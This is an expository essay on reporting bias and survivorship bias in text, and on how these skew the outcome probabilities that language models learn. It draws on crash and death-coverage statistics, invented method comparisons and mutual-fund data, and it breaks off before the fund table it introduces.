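# Reporting bias in text and what it does to language models' estimates of outcomes

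## How selective reporting changes an estimate taken from text

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. A local newspaper reports the house that burned down but not the thousands that didn't, so a reader who knew the town only from its newspaper would greatly overestimate how common fires are.

Selective reporting now matters to more than newspaper readers, because people ask language models whether a treatment will work, what a new policy will do, or how a program will behave after a change. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, its corpus. A good answer to these questions needs outcome statistics, meaning the probability of each outcome after a given action. A model that takes these statistics from its corpus relies on the cases that somebody chose to write about.

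Researchers noticed the problem before large language models existed. Programs that extracted general knowledge from web text mostly relied on counting, assuming that a statement that appeared more often was more likely to be true. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the possible discrepancy between reality and its description in text "reporting bias." They examined how text can misrepresent how often people perform an action, such as breathing or murdering; how common a property is, such as having a spleen; and how likely an outcome is after an action, such as a glass breaking when someone drops it.

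"Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) counts how often text mentions various actions and properties, and finds far more mentions of murder than of hugging. Outcomes are harder to count, because an action and its result often appear in different sentences and a simple count misses the link. The paper also acknowledges that a full model of the bias would need real-world frequencies to compare with the textual ones, and that nobody has collected these for most actions. Bias in how outcomes are reported is therefore the hardest kind to measure, although it matters most to someone choosing what to do.

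### What next-word prediction fits

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it passages from the corpus and adjust it to give more probability to the word that came next. This produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In post-training, they train the base model to be an assistant. Selective reporting enters during pretraining, through the prediction error that this stage minimises.

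That quantity is the cross-entropy loss: for each word, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. Suppose that N passages in the corpus describe attempts of the same kind, that a fraction y of them end with "it worked", and that the rest end with "it failed". A model that puts probability x on "it worked" collects a total loss of

−N · y · ln x − N · (1 − y) · ln(1 − x)

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to x to zero gives x = y. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) works through this case and concludes that the loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probability, x, equals the relative frequency in the training data, y. Attempts that nobody described do not enter the loss. If 88% of the described attempts succeeded but 60% of all attempts did, a model that answers 88% has a loss of about 0.37 per passage, and a model that answers 60% has a loss of about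 0.56, so training on those passages pushes the model away from the true rate.

No real model reaches this optimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means approximating the probability distribution that a sample came from, and notes that matching the training distribution perfectly would require a prohibitively large amount of training data. Real models also pool evidence across passages, some of which state frequencies directly, such as accident tables and medical reviews. The calculation gives the direction in which accounts of individual cases pull a model, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

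"The model's probability" can mean several things. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. When a base model continues a sentence about a toss, its probability for the word "heads" reflects how people write about coins, including any habit of mentioning heads. An assistant asked to guess the result is most accurate if it always says heads, so its probability of producing that word should approach 1 whether the coin is slightly or heavily biased. The coin's actual bias is the correct answer only when the model is asked to state the probability of heads. Wagner and Abend argue that a base model's continuation probabilities match real frequencies only if the training text consists of faithful reports in the proportions in which events occur. They expect such text to be rare, partly because of reporting bias.

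Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state the probability in words or numbers. They admit that the stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the events occur. But they regard this as a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which developers can improve, whereas a skew in the continuation probabilities follows from the training data and the loss. The argument is sound, but their approach makes the problem easier to address without removing it. If most of the training text about an action describes a selected set of cases, the model still has to infer from those cases how often the outcome occurs across all cases.

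Selective reporting matters most when the question is what a proposed plan will cause. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) opens with a software agent that writes and runs a database migration, where the harm may appear only a step or two after the action. Such an agent needs a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to before the agent carries it out, and recent agents get one by prompting a language model to simulate the outcome. What that language model has learned about migrations from stories comes only from the migrations that people wrote stories about. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. It adds that a planner that optimises over predictions tends to favour the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.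 This makes skewed outcome statistics worse than ordinary noise, because errors that would cancel out over a random set of actions do not cancel out over the actions a planner picks.

### The selection formula

The size of the distortion follows from counting. Write p(o|a) for the true probability of outcome o after action a. This is the base rate of the outcome, its frequency across all cases of that kind, reported or not. Write r(a,o) for the reporting rate, the share of cases with action a and outcome o that people write about. Out of N cases of the action, N · p(o|a) end in o, and N · p(o|a) · r(a,o) of those reach the corpus. Divide that by the number of cases that reach the corpus with any outcome at all, and N cancels:

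share of o in text after a = p(o|a) · r(a,o) ÷ [sum over all outcomes o′ of p(o′|a) · r(a,o′)]

This is Bayes' rule, where the evidence is that somebody wrote about the case. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) uses the same expression for any data set in which a case's outcome affects its chance of inclusion. Its running example is a job training programme whose participants are more likely to report their earnings when they earn more.

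The formula assumes that reports are truthful about the outcome, so all the distortion comes from which cases get reported. It also assumes that each case produces at most one text. If a case can produce several, r(a,o) becomes the average number of texts per case, which may exceed 1, and the arithmetic stays the same. One failure described in a thousand texts then has the same weight as a thousand failures described in one text each.

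With two outcomes, success and failure, the formula takes a simpler shape in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds in text = true odds × r(a,success) ÷ r(a,failure)

The last factor is the reporting ratio, the reporting rate of one outcome divided by that of the other for the same action. The estimate depends on the two rates only through this ratio, which is 5 whether people write about 10% of successes and 2% of failures or about one success in 10,000 and one failure in 50,000.

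The same reporting ratio distorts estimates of rare and common outcomes differently. If an accident follows an action once in a thousand times, and people are 50 times as likely to write about the accident as about an uneventful case, accidents make up nearly 5% of the written cases, almost 48 times their true rate. With the same reporting ratio, an outcome that happens half the time would make up 98% of the written cases, which nearly doubles its rate and adds 48 percentage points. The multiple is more useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, and the difference in percentage points for comparing two ordinary options.

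If an outcome never happens, p(o|a) is zero, and its share of true reports is zero too, however eager people are to report it. Text should therefore separate possible from impossible events quite well, but likely from unlikely ones less well. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found a pattern of this sort in models released between 2018 and 2023. They suggested reporting bias as one possible cause, since impossible events are nearly absent from corpora while unlikely ones are overrepresented. An outcome that nobody writes about is absent from the text, however common it is. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote that Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its database from that time was.

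### Two methods whose ranking reverses

Planners mostly need to compare actions. Reporting bias may not affect every option equally, so it can change how the options rank. An invented example shows when this happens.

If method A succeeds 60% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 600 successes and 400 failures. If its users write up 10% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the corpus will contain 60 accounts of success and 8 of failure, so 88% of the accounts will be successes.

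Method B succeeds 80% of the time. It is the standard option, so its users write up only 1% of their successes, but failures surprise them and they write up 5% of those. Out of 1,000 attempts, 8 of the 800 successes and 10 of the 200 failures reach the corpus. Successes make up 8 of the 18 reports, or 44%.

A reader of these accounts would choose A over B, because A appears to work 88% of the time and B 44%, when the true rates are 60% for A and 80% for B. The reporting ratio multiplies the odds of success, so A's ratio of 5 raises its odds from 1.5 to 7.5, and B's ratio of one fifth lowers its odds from 4 to 0.8.

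Other reporting habits would have left the same two methods in the right order:

| What the reporting rate depends on | Invented reporting rates | A's success share in text | B's success share in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (people report every case) | 100% throughout | 60% | 80% |
| The method only | 10% of A's cases, 1% of B's | 60% | 80% |
| The outcome only | 10% of successes, 2% of failures | 88% | 95% |
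| Method and outcome together | A: 10% of successes, 2% of failures; B: 1% of successes, 5% of failures | 88% | 44% |

If people write ten times as much about method A as about method B, the estimated success rates are not biased as long as people report each method's successes and failures at the same rate, because that rate cancels within each method. If people prefer to report successes, and do so equally for both methods, both estimates rise and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7, but B stays ahead.

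*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) compares two groups by the odds ratio, the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. It shows that the odds ratio among the selected cases equals the true odds ratio multiplied by a single term, which in this report's terms is the reporting ratio of one action divided by the reporting ratio of the other. If the reporting rate depends only on the action or only on the outcome, the term equals 1 and selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In the invented example, the term is 5 divided by one fifth, or 25, so the true odds ratio of A to B is 0.375 but the odds ratio in text is about 9.4.

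B's true odds are 2.67 times A's, so the estimates put A ahead of B only if A's reporting ratio is more than 2.67 times B's. The closer two methods' true odds are, the smaller the difference in reporting habits needed to reverse their order.

Fashion can also bias text against the fashionable method, which few people would guess. Suppose, again with invented rates, that people write up 6% of a fashionable method's successes and 4% of its failures, but 3% of an unfashionable method's successes and 1% of its failures. Success adds two percentage points to the reporting rate for either method, and fashion adds three. The reporting ratio is 1.5 for the fashionable method and 3 for the unfashionable one, so text halves the odds ratio in favour of the fashionable method. Jiang and Ding prove more generally that if the action and the outcome both raise the chance of selection, and their effects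 add, the association between them in the selected cases is either understated or correct. Knowing only the direction of people's reporting habits can therefore be enough to tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

A larger corpus reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to selective reporting. With 68 accounts of method A, a standard 95% interval for the success share runs from about 81% to 96%. With 6,800 accounts, it narrows to between 87.5% and 89%. Both intervals are centered on about 88% and exclude the true value of 60%.

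Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, documented the same thing in a case where the true figure later became known. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points above the benchmark from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. An online panel with about 1,000 responses a week was off by about 4 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey in April 2021.

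They explain the failure by splitting the error of a sample average into three factors and multiplying them:

error = (correlation between a case's value and its being in the sample) × √((N − n) ÷ n) × (standard deviation of the value)

Here N is the number of cases in the population and n the number in the sample. For method A, with 1,000 attempts and 68 accounts, the factors are about 0.156, 3.70 and 0.49. Their product is 0.28, the gap between 88% and 60%. A correlation of only 0.156 between succeeding and appearing in the corpus is enough to produce this 28-point error. If a thousand times as many people tried method A and had the same writing habits, the corpus would hold a thousand times as many accounts, but n ÷ N and the correlation would not change, so the error would stay at 28 points. The error shrinks only if people write about a larger fraction of all cases or if success has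 less influence on whether they write.

Reporting bias also affects models that learn from captioned pictures, because captions leave out what seems obvious. Someone describing a photo of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of openly available models that match images to text, trained on collections of 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. More computation did not improve the models' answers to questions about whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. It helped very slightly on questions involving negation, but the researchers extrapolated that no practical amount would bring the models to human level. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the habits that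 lead people to leave out the obvious do not change with scale.

Their evidence concerns missing kinds of statement and older image models, so it supports the point about outcome statistics only by analogy. They found that the best commercial systems did far better, and one answered 97% of the before-and-after questions correctly, but the makers of these systems do not disclose their data. This result does not contradict the arithmetic, which concerns text of the same kind. Accident registers, server logs and clinical trial records include the uneventful cases, so a page of such data can improve an estimate more than a million further anecdotes can.

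### The same text from different worlds

Even a careful reader cannot detect and correct the bias from accounts of method A alone, because different combinations of success rate and selective reporting produce the same share of successes in the corpus. A success share of 88% fits a method that works 60% of the time with a reporting ratio of 5, or one that works 20% of the time with a reporting ratio of 30. It also fits a method that works 88% of the time with no selective reporting, or one that works 95% of the time and whose failures people report two and a half times as readily as its successes.

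Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, from selected data alone, an analyst can recover the probability of an outcome given an action if and only if selection is independent of the outcome once the action is fixed. When that condition fails, no estimation method will converge on the right answer, however many samples it has, unless the analyst adds assumptions or outside data. They prove the simplest case much as above, by constructing two worlds with the same distribution in the sample but different distributions in the population.

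Statisticians who use official records to estimate a number of events, rather than a share, have the same problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) describes it for assaults. If assaults occur at some average rate and victims report each with some probability, the reports depend only on the product of the two. An average of five reports a year fits 100 assaults with one in 20 reported, or 10 assaults with half reported. The study therefore uses outside information on both quantities. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) address the same problem in residents' calls about damaged street trees in New York. A neighbourhood with few calls may have few damaged trees or residents who seldom call. Liu and colleagues prove that first reports alone cannot distinguish these cases,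 so they use repeat calls about the same tree.

Knowing how many cases went unreported is not enough to correct an estimate if nobody knows how those cases ended. Suppose an analyst learns that there were 1,000 attempts with method A, of which the corpus reports 60 successes and 8 failures. The true success rate could be anywhere from 6%, if all 932 unreported attempts failed, to 99.2%, if they all succeeded. The analyst could narrow this range by finding out what happened in a random 100 of the unreported attempts. In the example, about 58 of them would be successes, and the estimate would return to 60%.

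A language model is in a somewhat better position than a reader who has only the 68 accounts, because its corpus also contains registers, surveys and remarks on what people fail to mention, presumably including Gordon and Van Durme's paper. These are outside information in the sense the theorem requires. A model could in principle combine them with the accounts, much as a sensible person discounts testimonials, but the loss on the accounts themselves does not train it to do so.

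### Selection and confounding

Confounding is another reason an observed success rate can mislead. It arises when a third factor affects both the choice of action and the outcome, whereas selection bias arises from which cases enter the data. Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, call the two biases "fundamentally different", and either can occur without the other.

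Another invented example shows confounding without reporting bias. Skilled teams succeed 80% of the time and unskilled teams 40%, whichever method they use, and there are equally many of each. Three quarters of the skilled teams choose method A, as do one quarter of the unskilled teams. Every team writes up every attempt, so there is no reporting bias. The record then shows a 70% success rate for A and 50% for B. Both figures are accurate, but they mislead a team choosing between the methods, because switching would not change its chance of success. In the notation of causal inference, the record's success rate for A is P(success | A), the rate among teams that chose A. The decision depends on P(success | do(A)), the rate if every team were made to use A.

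Comparing teams of similar skill corrects for the confounding. If we calculate each method's success rate separately for skilled and unskilled teams, then weight the two rates by each group's share of all teams, A and B both come out at 60%. Assigning the methods at random also corrects for it, without anyone having to measure skill.

Neither remedy corrects for selective reporting. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns two methods, A and B, and each succeeds 60% of the time. Users of A write up 10% of their successes and 2% of their failures, while users of B write up 2% of their successes and 10% of their failures. In the resulting text, A appears to succeed 88% of the time and B 23%, even though the experiment was flawless and the methods are equally good. Bareinboim and colleagues warn that selection bias can rarely be detected in either experimental or observational studies. A model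 forecasting a plan's effect has to infer what happened in all cases from the written ones, and what an action caused from what followed it. Randomised evidence solves only the second problem.

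## Routine outcomes left out and dramatic ones written up

How often people report something depends on whether they think it is worth telling, and Gordon and Van Durme trace this to two habits. First, people follow the maxim of quantity, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out in the 1970s: a speaker should give listeners as much information as they need and no more. They therefore leave out what listeners already know or can work out. Second, they pass on whatever people find interesting, however rare it is.

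In the selection formula, the maxim of quantity lowers the reporting rate of expected outcomes, and interest raises the reporting rate of striking ones. The two effects usually favor the same outcomes, because striking outcomes tend to be rare. They conflict when an outcome is both expected and important, such as deaths in a war.

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people write down:

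1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. Nobody describes "the man with two legs" or explains that after paying for a book they owned it. People do mention that a car they crashed was a write-off, because a crash can also end in a small dent.
2. The more people care about something, the more likely they are to mention it, even if it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire in California count the homes that burned and the people who died, but rarely the chipmunks.
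3. People seldom mention a trivial fact, however unusual it is. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little to report.
4. Reporting bias varies by genre. Sports pages give matches far more space than crimes, and a tabloid and a business newspaper each favour different events.
5. Some basic knowledge almost never appears in text, because people are born with it or learn it by handling things before they can talk. For example, solid objects keep their shape, and nobody can walk through a wall.

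In their example, a planner needs to know that a dropped glass may break, but few people bother to write that down. It appears indirectly in sentences like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where "but" shows that the speaker expected it to break. A program that counts stated outcomes would record one glass that survived and none that broke, even though a reader who understands the sentence learns that dropped glasses often break.

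Someone who drops a glass decides whether to tell the story and, if so, whether to state the ending. People whose glass bounced usually have nothing to tell, so most glasses that survive are never mentioned. Some breaks also go unstated, because a person who complains about sweeping the kitchen floor after dropping a glass may leave the listener to infer that it broke. A count of stated outcomes can therefore overstate or understate how often glasses break. The damage from a car crash is harder to predict, so people usually state it, and most of the distortion should come from minor crashes that nobody writes about.

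### What word counts show

To measure the bias, Gordon and Van Durme used phrase counts that Google compiled from about a trillion words of web text around 2006. "Murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times, although everybody breathes and very few people commit murder. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have more losers than winners. Four neutral phrases that losers might prefer, such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", add only 22,512 mentions. People write about winning an Academy Award more than three times as often as about being a nominee, even though every winner is also a nominee.

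Their crash table comes closest to measuring outcomes, because official statistics give the true frequencies. It compares travel in the United States in 2006 with web mentions of phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident". The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
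| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Flying is far safer than travelling by car or motorcycle. Per mile, a motorcycle is about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Someone who judged danger by mentions per million miles would get 91 for planes, 22 for motorcycles and 1 for cars, and would rank flying as the most dangerous. Uneven reporting puts the options in the wrong order, as it did for the two invented methods.

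Such counts have serious limits. The mentions come from web pages about any year or country, but the crashes come from one country in one year, so 7,276 is only a rough index of attention. A single famous crash may account for thousands of mentions. The counts also depend on wording. A runner who finished fourth may never write "lost", and Gordon and Van Durme's program for finding general claims in text extracted the claim that lies may be true from mentions of the film *True Lies*. A count of single phrases also cannot give the probability that a dropped glass will break.

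These problems can't explain a gap of several thousand to one, but smaller gaps are weaker evidence. For example, brown hair appears about 1.6 times as often as red hair in the counts, and nobody can tell how far that is from the true ratio without population figures.

Counting how often a claim appears in text helps to weed out errors, but it doesn't show how common something is. The extraction program found the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. In an evaluation of 480 of its claims, people gave higher acceptability ratings to those it had found more than once than to those it had found only once, but further repetition made little difference.

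### Causes of death in the press

Deaths allow a better measurement of reporting bias because official statistics record a cause for each one. If each death is a case and its cause is the outcome, comparing newspaper reports with the official counts gives the reporting ratio of any two causes.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, counted the deaths reported in the daily newspaper of Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days spread over 1975. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes on their list, among them diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 111 from all diseases combined. In the national statistics, disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide, so a death from homicide was about 230 times as likely to be reported as a death from disease.

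Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a companion study of newspaper coverage in 1979. *Charting Death*, on the site Seenthis, quotes their main finding that newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. In the same quotation, diseases kill almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides. The ratio is about 92 in Lichtenstein's figures, so "1,000" is probably a copying error for "100".

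Later counts cover far more text and show bias in the same direction. Nieman Lab (2019), a Harvard site about journalism, describes a student project by Owen Shen that compared deaths in the United States with coverage in *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. Heart disease's share of coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths, while homicide's was about 31 times its share of deaths and terrorism's about 3,900 times.

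The newest comparison, Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), covers 2023 deaths in the United States from the 12 leading causes, drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the Fox News website, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets differ politically but gave each cause a similar share of coverage.

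In *The New York Times*, homicide received 43 times the coverage that its share of deaths would suggest, and terrorism more than 18,000 times. The terrorism figure needs care because it rests on only 16 deaths, all in the United States, while the article count includes terrorism in conflicts, as Acisu (2025) explains in the method notes to *Does the news reflect what we die from?* The ratio implies that terrorism took up about 12% of the newspaper's articles in the comparison. An earlier article of the same name, the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), puts terrorism at 0.06% of deaths worldwide in 2016. Against that share, 12% would still be about 200 times too much.

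Press coverage also barely follows changes in the number of deaths. Isch's *Death in the news* compared monthly deaths from 14 risks with articles in major US newspapers from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* puts the total at 823,406 articles. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for about 2% of the changes in coverage.

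*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) looked at underlying causes of death such as tobacco and poor diet. In one media database, the rank correlation between deaths and mentions was −0.02, practically zero. Tobacco received the least attention in that database, although it caused nearly 16% of US deaths in 2017.

The maxim of quantity explains much of this. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so, as Our World in Data points out, a newspaper that covered those deaths would run the same headline every day. Few readers would want a newspaper that sampled deaths at random, but a corpus that includes newspapers also reflects their choices about what to cover.

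### Whether readers inherit the skew

Lichtenstein and colleagues also studied what people believed about the same 41 causes of death. They formed 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. The true ratios ranged from 1.25:1 to about 100,000:1.

Participants could generally pick the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students also ranked tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people.

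In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Heart disease, for instance, killed about 738,000 people a year, but the average estimate was below 26,000. Estimates for dramatic causes such as homicide, floods and tornadoes were also high compared with those for other causes of similar frequency, while estimates for diabetes and asthma were low.

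Estimates of homicide and suicide show how much the newspaper's skew may have affected its readers. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the Eugene newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often. Participants who compared the two directly judged homicide to be five to seven times as common. Those who estimated each total separately put homicide only 13% to 26% above suicide. Both methods produced an error in the same direction as the newspaper's skew, but the size of the error depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

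Lichtenstein and colleagues warned one group that publicity and vividness distort such judgements and asked them to allow for this, but they did no better than a group without the warning. In a second attempt, participants saw earlier wrong answers and tried to improve them. On average, 53.8% of those who had read an explanation of the errors moved closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% of those who had not.

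Textbooks came to cite the study as evidence that the press distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the original researchers had never tested this pattern statistically. Pachur screened 816 articles and found two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both judgements and media coverage for these causes. Pachur ranked the causes by true frequency, by coverage and by judged frequency, then tested whether the 22 dramatic causes ranked too high and the 17 undramatic ones too low.

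Media coverage favoured dramatic causes in all three data sets. The combined coverage data were about 2,400 times as probable if coverage differs between dramatic and undramatic causes as if it does not. People's judgements favoured dramatic causes only in the American data from the 1970s. Across all three data sets, the judgements were about seven times as probable if they do not differ between the two kinds of cause as if they do.

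This supports a narrower claim than the article's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". Someone who thinks heart disease kills 26,000 people and botulism kills 400 has ranked the two correctly, so a test based on ranks misses the flattening that Lichtenstein and colleagues found. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, a British study, still finds that people overestimate the rarer kinds of avoidable death and underestimate the common ones. When Pachur added eight data sets that had judgements but no media measure, the evidence became inconclusive, and one of the two ways of classifying dramatic causes showed a small effect.

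Pachur's conclusion is also about estimated frequencies, not fear. In a survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. People who worry about crime may seek out crime news, so the survey does not show whether the news causes the worry.

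Pachur attributes the accurate rankings to people having better evidence than the news. The number of deaths that people could recall among friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their judgements in all three data sets, and media coverage did not add to the prediction overall. Ranking causes of death by these recalled deaths also came closer to the true ranking than ranking them by media coverage. A person's social circle is a small sample and has its own bias, since students know few people old enough to die of a stroke, but it isn't skewed towards dramatic deaths as news coverage is.

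A skewed source therefore need not skew people's judgment if they have other evidence. This may also be why the warnings failed. People who know that newspapers exaggerate homicide still don't know by how much, and a second sample gives them something to compare. They are most vulnerable without one. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the pilot Richard Bach on a nervous young couple whose only knowledge of flying came from headlines about crashes. The couple had never read about a small plane that took off and landed safely.

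Language models can't estimate how common an outcome is by counting cases among their relatives, but the official records in their training text could serve as a second sample. Work that Kauf and colleagues review suggests that models overcome reporting bias to some extent.

### Genres that lean in opposite directions

Newspapers favour disasters, but the direction of reporting bias depends on why people write, and it varies even among news outlets. *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (2023) estimates how readily each outlet reports positive and adverse events, and measures imbalance by how far apart the two tendencies are. Outlets with a questionable reputation strongly favoured adverse events. Most reliable outlets were balanced, with a slight preference for positive events, and a small group with a strongly pro-science position heavily favoured positive events. A balanced outlet is not necessarily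 accurate, since positive and adverse events may not be equally common.

Obituaries are different because newspapers choose them by who died and mention the cause only in passing. When Acisu included articles that mentioned a cause of death only once, coverage of strokes, cancer, Alzheimer's disease, and kidney and liver disease rose, mostly because of obituaries, but the overall picture changed little. Whether someone gets an obituary hardly depends on the cause of death, but the people who get them are an unusual group, so obituaries would be a better guide to causes of death among the famous than among everyone.

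Reporting rates for the same kind of event also vary between countries. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* used interviews about 155 suicides in India to estimate that newspapers had covered 39.4% of them. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a literature review, cites a finding that only 1% of Australian suicides became public through the media. If suicide were equally common in both countries, a reader who relied on press reports would think it about 40 times as common in India.

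Software probably offers a sharper contrast. People post on a help forum because something has gone wrong, while the author of a tutorial normally shows the version that worked. There seems to be no published count of how often the same procedure succeeds in forum posts and in tutorials, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 100,000 people install a program and 95% succeed. If 1 in 50 of those who fail and 1 in 5,000 of those who succeed post on a forum, the forum contains 100 failures and 19 successes, so 16% of the installs reported there succeeded. If 1 in 1,000 of those who succeed writes a tutorial and nobody writes one about a failure, there are 95 tutorials, all about successful installs.

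Pooling the forum posts and tutorials gives 114 successes in 214 accounts, or 53%. With ten times as many tutorials, the pooled rate would be 91%, although the program would be no more reliable. The opposite biases cancel only if the corpus happens to contain the two genres in the right proportion. Forum posts can still show which errors occur, and tutorials can show what a correct installation looks like, but neither gives the failure rate.

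## Success stories and accounts written after the outcome is known

People can post on a forum when an installation fails, but they often have no reason to write about it when their company fails. The company stops publishing annual reports, its staff take other jobs and its website goes offline, so anyone who later studies such companies mostly finds the ones still trading. Survivorship bias is the error of judging from cases that lasted or succeeded because the others left no record. In the selection formula, closure pushes the reporting rate of failure towards zero.

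Most of the accounts that do exist were written by people who already knew the outcome, and that knowledge affects which details they include.

### How a risky practice comes to look profitable

Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) examines how leaving out failed firms affects management advice. Organisations learn from others, but they can observe only those that still exist, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Denrell showed that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance across all firms, including those that failed.

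Invented figures show how this works:

1. Suppose that 100 cautious firms each earn 5% a year on their capital.
2. Another 100 firms follow a risky strategy. Half of them earn 25% and half lose 15%, so their average is also 5%.
3. The firms that lost 15% close or abandon the strategy.
4. An observer surveys the firms that still follow each strategy. The 100 cautious ones earn 5%, and the 50 risky ones earn 25%.

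The observer concludes that the risky strategy adds 20 percentage points, when it adds nothing. Every figure in the survey is correct.

Real returns vary more smoothly, but the result is similar if they follow a bell curve. Suppose that a firm closes when its return falls below some cut-off b. If μ is the true average return and σ its standard deviation, then

average among survivors = μ + σ · φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (b − μ) ÷ σ

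Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of firms above the cut-off. The second term is the survivorship bias, and it grows as returns become more spread out. With a cut-off of zero, the formula gives these results for three invented practices:

| Practice | True average return | Standard deviation | Firms that survive | Average among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
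| Cautious | 5% | 5 points | 84% | 6.4% |
| Risky | 5% | 15 points | 63% | 14.0% |
| Risky and harmful | 2% | 15 points | 55% | 12.7% |

The third practice lowers its users' returns by an average of three points a year, yet its survivors earn about twice as much as the cautious survivors. The distortion grows if writers look only at outstanding firms. Out of 1,000 firms using each practice, about 91 risky firms and 63 firms using the harmful practice would earn more than 25%, but probably no cautious firm would. A book about those outstanding firms would correctly report that all of them took bold risks.

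This is consistent with the earlier result that selection by outcome alone leaves the comparison between two methods intact, because that result concerns the odds of one outcome against another. The survivors' accounts give the right odds of a spectacular year against an ordinary one, and those odds are better for risky firms. But the accounts leave out closures, and the high average depends on that omission.

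Denrell's paper extends the argument beyond deliberate risk-taking. Among surviving organisations, unreliable and uninformed practices look better than reliable and informed ones, and concentrating resources looks better than spreading them. Some firms that put all their resources into one product, or act on poor information, get lucky and survive, while the unlucky ones fail and are no longer observed.

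In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell came to the idea. A seminar speaker had said that serial entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these were "characteristics that were also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". Someone who gives up early on a bad project, or can't raise money for it, loses little.

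### Mutual funds with and without the dead ones

Measuring survivorship bias requires records of the cases that disappeared. Mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares, come close to meeting this requirement because a fund's past returns can remain on file after it closes. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected data on 2,071 diversified US share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 had disappeared, 417 through mergers with other funds and 258 through liquidation.

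The funds that disappeared had returned about four percentage points a year less than the survivors. Carhart and colleagues then took every possible sample of a given length and calculated its average return twice, once with all funds and once with only those still open at the end. The returns below are relative to the average fund with the same investment objective.

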